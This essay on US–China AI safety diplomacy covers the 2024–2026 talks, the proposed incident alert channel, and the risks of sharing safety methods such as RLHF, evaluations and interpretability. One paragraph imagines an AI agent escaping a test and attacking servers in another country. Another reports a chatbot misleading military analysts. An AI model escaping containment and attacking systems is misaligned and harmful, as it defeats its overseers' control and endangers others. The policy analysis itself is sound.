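The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and failed. According to Knight and Singer, the United States sent government technical experts, while China sent diplomats more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. People familiar with the talks told The Economist that the Chinese officials refused to discuss safety until the United States lifted its export controls on advanced chips. The talks don't test Ding's theory, because one side was unwilling to discuss safety. The delegations could hardly have exchanged much know-how anyway, since only one had brought technical experts.

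Trump and Xi agreed in South Korea in October 2025 to "work together" on AI. At their Beijing summit in May 2026 they agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former American officials defended the plan partly by arguing that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may win support in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too. American visits to China's weapons laboratories in the 1990s had the same double purpose.

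On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks this time. Within a week, both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a formal dialogue, with the next exchange due in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. Their wording is nearly identical, except that the Americans call the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

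The two sides agreed on a channel but left most of its workings undecided. In late September, Huxiu reported that they had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. As late as 17 November, public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or explain what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

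Bessent had higher hopes for the November meeting. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which is very close to what Knight and Singer proposed. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account that the two leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met, whether anyone exchanged testing practices, or whether the alert channel works yet. That same week, the US Commerce Department further tightened China's access to advanced chips. Trump told the wider Shenzhen gathering that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two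 countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

None of this yet amounts to technical cooperation in Ding's sense. The treasury secretary leads for the American side, and the September discussion of AI took place within consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions is valuable if both armed forces keep it, but it contains so little technical know-how that leaders can make it without engineers.

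The order is also the reverse of the Russian case, where the engineers came first. Starting at the top could still work, since approval from both countries' leaders also helped the Russian work. The incident channel might produce the missing contact between engineers. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in one country and starts attacking servers in the other. The officials receiving the alert would want to know which model it was, how it got out and how to recognize its traffic, and they would need engineers to answer those questions. If the same engineers took part each time, they would get to know each other. That would require the governments to staff the channel with technical people and use it for small incidents as well as emergencies.

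Unofficial channels have a similar gap. Technology executives and retired officials from both countries have held several dialogues, some of them secret, but participants told The Economist that the necessary technical experts were often absent. Knight and Singer propose bringing in researchers who are close to the Chinese government but outside it, such as those at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. These would be serious counterparts; in July 2025 the Shanghai lab tested 18 language models across seven areas of extreme risk and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. Knight and Singer also suggest that Britain's AI Security Institute could talk to each side when relations between Washington and Beijing are bad.

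Ding has given some reason to think that China would use safety know-how. He told Schmidt Sciences that one of his projects began with the puzzling finding that China has a "remarkable safety record" in high-risk fields such as civil aviation and nuclear power. In nuclear power, at least, Chinese specialists had spent long periods learning from American regulators. The record may not carry over to AI, because aircraft and reactors change slowly and have strong regulators, but it counts against the idea that Chinese institutions are generally careless with dangerous technology.

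He is less hopeful about the timing. He told The Economist that the historical evidence suggests "you only see real momentum after a tragic accident". His examples were the global standards that followed the Bhopal chemical disaster of 1984 and the Chernobyl meltdown of 1986. Gene editing also fits the pattern, since China tightened its rules after the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins.

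The September agreement may have had a small push of this kind. Two days before the Manhattan talks, according to Huxiu, CNN reported that an AI chatbot had led American military analysts to believe that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board the ship before a senior analyst found that the intelligence was baseless. But neither government has linked the episode to the agreement, and they had already promised talks in May.

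If a disaster made Washington and Beijing eager to cooperate, they could exchange testing frameworks and incident reports within days. Helping each other with the safeguards inside their models would take longer, because engineers who hadn't spent years getting to know each other would first have to work out what they could safely share.

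## Capability leakage, riskier use and distrust

Many methods that make an AI system safer also make it more useful, unlike a lock on a nuclear warhead, which doesn't make the explosion any bigger. A government that helps a rival with AI safety may therefore strengthen the rival too. This capability leakage is the most serious objection to sharing AI safety methods, and RAND describes several ways it could happen.

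### Methods that do both jobs

RLHF, which trains a model on people's preferences, is the most direct example. RAND points out that a developer can use it to instil Communist Party ideology just as well as respect for freedom and equality. It also makes a model far more useful. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned with RLHF to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

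Developers can also use a safety test to train the dangerous skill it was meant to detect. A test of hacking skill, for example, needs target systems and an automatic way to check whether the model broke in. A developer can train a model to hack by running it against those targets thousands of times and rewarding the attempts that succeed.

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, can also advance capabilities, though less predictably. Researchers hope it will eventually provide evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. But according to RAND, a few of its discoveries have inspired more efficient basic designs for AI systems, which make the systems cheaper to build but no safer. The efficiency gains would particularly help Chinese developers, because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips.

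A careful government can limit what it reveals by sharing a hacking test if it explains how to run one while keeping the targets secret, much as Knight and Singer propose. It can't split RLHF in the same way, because the same training produces the safer behaviour and the better product. With interpretability, nobody knows in advance which finding will be valuable.

How much safety and capability overlap in practice depends partly on how safety is measured. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models to see whether higher scores on common safety benchmarks went with greater capability or more computing power used in training. Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, so a developer could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

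This is weaker evidence of leakage than it may seem. A high correlation across models shows that capable models tend to score well on a safety benchmark, not that a safety method makes a model more capable, which is the objection to sharing. To measure that, researchers would have to apply the method to one model and compare its abilities before and after. OpenAI's GPT-3 comparison comes close, but RLHF is an extreme case. Training a model to refuse questions about pathogens would probably add very little to its abilities. The benchmark result does suggest a risk in sharing tests, because if a safety test mostly measures general ability, a rival that works to raise its score may just end up with a more capable model.

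One reply to the whole objection is that China's researchers are good enough to discover most of these methods themselves, so withholding them only causes a delay. RAND partly accepts this, but answers that a technical lead of even a few months could be important, especially if AI progress speeds up. However, if progress is so fast that a short lead is valuable, a rival could also do a lot of damage in those months with a powerful model it doesn't know how to control.

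Keeping a rival behind may also lead it to take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in a simulated race chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that accumulated risk for them. Falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe kind. The participants were individuals rather than governments, and they could not offer competitors help with safety. But if Chinese laboratories react in the same way, withholding safety methods to protect a lead would leave them with fewer safeguards and more reason to take risks.

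### Choosing what to share

The non-technical topics that RAND prefers include risk management, incident reporting, agreeing on "red lines" that mark when a system's abilities or behaviour call for greater concern, and exchanging lessons on how to run a national AI safety institute. The United States could learn from these discussions too, since in early 2025 all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea.

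Discussing these topics reveals few technical secrets and, on Ding's account, requires little trust because the topics are simple. It also offers less protection, since an engineer with a shared definition of a red line knows when to worry but still may not know how to keep a model from crossing it.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look for technical work that rivals could do together at an acceptable risk. They consider four dangers. Cooperation might advance the most capable AI everywhere, or it might help one side catch up with the other. It might expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure. It might also give a partner a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They treat the first two separately because a gain shared equally leaves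 the gap between the rivals unchanged but can still make the technology more dangerous.

They apply these tests to four areas of research:

| Area | Example | Main worry | What limits the worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's hardware and security, or a partner may build in a way to fake compliance | The two sides can restrict checks to agreed claims and develop the tools in the open |
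| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country may steer the standards to its own advantage | Protocols mostly write down what both sides already know |
| Infrastructure | A joint computing cluster, or software for running tests | A partner may tamper with it or use it to build more capable AI | Both sides can see how a shared system is used, and general testing software reveals little |
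| Evaluations | Tests of a model's hacking ability | The techniques that bring out a model's best performance also improve it | The two sides can choose less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased answers |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and shared protocols are easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification is easier because it confirms a claim that someone has already made. An inspector who confirms the size of a training run learns almost nothing about how to build a better model. Similarly, under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let foreign aircraft fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

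Evaluations do worse partly because a good tester has to draw out a model's best performance. Telling a language model to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved its performance on many tasks. A tester who didn't know this technique would underestimate how dangerous a model was. But a developer who learned it from the tester could build it into a product, as some developers have.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, nevertheless wants the two countries to talk about testing. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". Each government makes its own systems safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does, and they exchange enough information to improve that work and to know roughly what the other is doing. Binding agreements would be a bonus. Sheehan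 thinks methods of testing for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control, would be among the most valuable things to share.

Sheehan admits that learning to test for an ability can be close to learning how to build it, and wants shared methods to improve safety much more than capability. If a hypothetical method made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Sheehan would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. If direct technical exchange looked too risky, the two sides could discuss their broader approaches instead.

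Bucknall and colleagues disagree with Sheehan less than their ranking suggests. They compare the risks of each area, leave the benefits to later research, and say that countries need not avoid the harder areas. Sheehan starts from the benefits, and the same topic can be among the riskiest to discuss and among the most worthwhile.

The 25-to-2 bargain is hard to judge because safety and capability have no common unit. A 2 percent gain in capability could matter a great deal if it took a model from almost being able to plan an attack to being able to plan one. The bargain also doesn't account for how the rival would use the safer model.

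### Safer systems, used more

RAND worries that the AI equivalent of seatbelts and brakes could help Chinese organizations "drive faster and more dangerously". American officials similarly feared that Pakistan might keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it had better locks. With AI, the danger is that people will give a more reliable model more important work. An army might put a somewhat safer but still unreliable system in a position where a mistake could start a crisis.

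A made-up example shows how this could cancel the benefit of sharing. Suppose a country's AI systems cause 100 accidents a year, and a shared method cuts accidents per use by 25 percent. If use stayed the same, there would be 75 accidents a year. But if the country responded by using the systems a third more, there would be 100 again (75 × 4/3).

More generally, if a method cuts the accident rate by a fraction *s*, the gain disappears when use grows by *s*/(1 − *s*). Halving the rate helps unless use doubles, while cutting it by 90 percent helps unless use grows tenfold. Riskier use is therefore a much weaker objection to an excellent safeguard than to a mediocre one, and most current AI safeguards are closer to mediocre.

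The kind of use matters as well as the amount. If the accident rate is the same in the new uses but each accident does ten times as much harm, a rise in use of about 3 percent cancels the 25 percent improvement. Military uses are therefore the main concern, even though they may be a small share of the total.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar effect in a model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. A perpetual race can be sustained only when that risk is low. This suggests that a shared safety method could backfire by removing the fear that had kept both sides cautious. However, the model is about how fast two firms advance, not about one state helping another. A faster race could also still be safer overall if each step were less dangerous.

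Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, which is a point in favour of talks. Sheehan expects governments with no information about each other's testing to assume the worst and race harder. An exchange that reveals a little about both sides might therefore slow them down, even if it also makes their systems safer.

Whether riskier use would cancel the gain from sharing depends on what is holding the rival back now. Chinese developers don't seem to be waiting for better safeguards before releasing their models, so help with safety probably wouldn't lead to many more releases. The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* reports that when DeepSeek released its v4 model in April 2026, the accompanying documents omitted safeguards common in American laboratories. Most of the safety gain would therefore probably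 remain for commercial models. The objection is stronger for military systems, because armies may be more cautious about systems they can't rely on.

### Suspicion on both sides

A rival may refuse a safety method even if sharing it would leak no capabilities and would not encourage riskier use. The Economist reports that some people in China fear that sharing safety data is a ruse to take the country's technical secrets, and that others suspect American laboratories of using safety concerns to control how AI develops. Tong Zhao, an arms-control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, says that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior partner. Chinese officials remember the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century and are wary of any deal that might slow China down or keep it in second place.

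In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, gave Chinese officials more grounds for suspicion with an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development, which he said would need China's cooperation. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the same essay urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China so that the United States would stay ahead. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering". *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that calls for a slowdown came across in China as an American attempt to keep its lead. Amodei may well have been sincere about the danger, but an official in Beijing could reasonably see that his proposal favoured the United States.

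A country can reject a slowdown and still care about safety. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes an analyst who says that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, but also reports that Beijing was releasing an updated framework for AI risks at about the same time. An offer to share safety methods has an advantage over a proposed joint slowdown because China can accept it without slowing down.

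Many Americans doubt that China means what it says. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, told The Economist that Chinese expressions of concern about AI safety are performative and meant "to make the Americans look bad". American diplomats also complain that China uses dialogue for political ends, pointing out that it broke off climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan.

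Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go much further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They expect China to sign AI agreements and then cheat. They argue that the courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't have to. In their view, China also gains when everyone else slows down, because it is behind in important areas. Inspectors couldn't catch the cheating, they say, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any visible change. Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China the chips, tools and expertise it needs, and move as fast as possible.

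Most of this is an argument against binding limits, but it applies less to sharing safety methods. A treaty fails if one side secretly breaks it. If the United States explains how to test for a dangerous ability and China ignores the advice, the United States loses only the information it gave away.

Dodge and Hochberg's historical example is more relevant. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes, and some of the technology and trained people later ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg say the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of the paper that contains this example. The example is a fair warning about sharing RLHF or a set of hacking tests, which a rival can use directly for other purposes, but it applies much less to a common definition of an AI incident.

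Sheehan thinks the two governments don't need to trust each other. The talks would give each side confidence that the other understands the technology and its risks. If Chinese officials say they take a danger "very seriously", the Americans needn't believe them, but they can ask how China tests for it. Detailed answers would show that someone had done the work, while vague ones would support Fedasiuk's view. Even good answers wouldn't prove that China will act on what it knows. Sheehan would also walk away if Chinese officials offered safety measures only in return for looser controls on chips.

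This seems workable for the fairly general exchanges that Sheehan has in mind, but it is less clear that it would work for the safeguards inside a model. By Ding's argument, engineers working on those safeguards need to trust each other enough to discuss particular failures. Confidence in the other side's competence might even make them more guarded, since a competent rival can do more with a careless remark.

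### The networks that carry both

Ding recognizes that the networks his solution relies on to pass safety know-how between engineers can also leak sensitive technology. Networks that are better at carrying tacit knowledge can also leak more, because people who have worked together for years talk more freely.

AI already has such networks, and knowledge has moved through them in both directions. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although these researchers still write most of their papers without foreign co-authors. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and the laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. An American official might count that as a leak, but in 2015 a team at the same laboratory introduced deep residual networks, a design that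 greatly advanced AI research around the world.

Ding's answer for nuclear weapons was that experienced engineers learn what they can safely say. That may be harder in AI, because discretion depends on recognizing what to keep secret. The Americans who used "negative guidance" with the Russians knew which facts about their warheads were secret. An AI researcher explaining how a model fails may not know that the explanation also points to a better way of training it. Ding himself notes that safety-monitoring data is hard to tell from development data, which suggests the same problem.

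Ding's theory can still address much of the distrust, since engineers who know each other well can reassure each other about hidden backdoors in a way diplomats can't. But it has no remedy for leakage through the method itself. If Chinese engineers learn a better form of RLHF, their models become more capable even if nobody carelessly reveals anything else. Closer cooperation between engineers would also make riskier use more likely, because riskier use begins only after a transfer succeeds. And leaders in either country who believe the other side's interest in safety is a trick can forbid the meetings where the engineers would have learned to trust each other.
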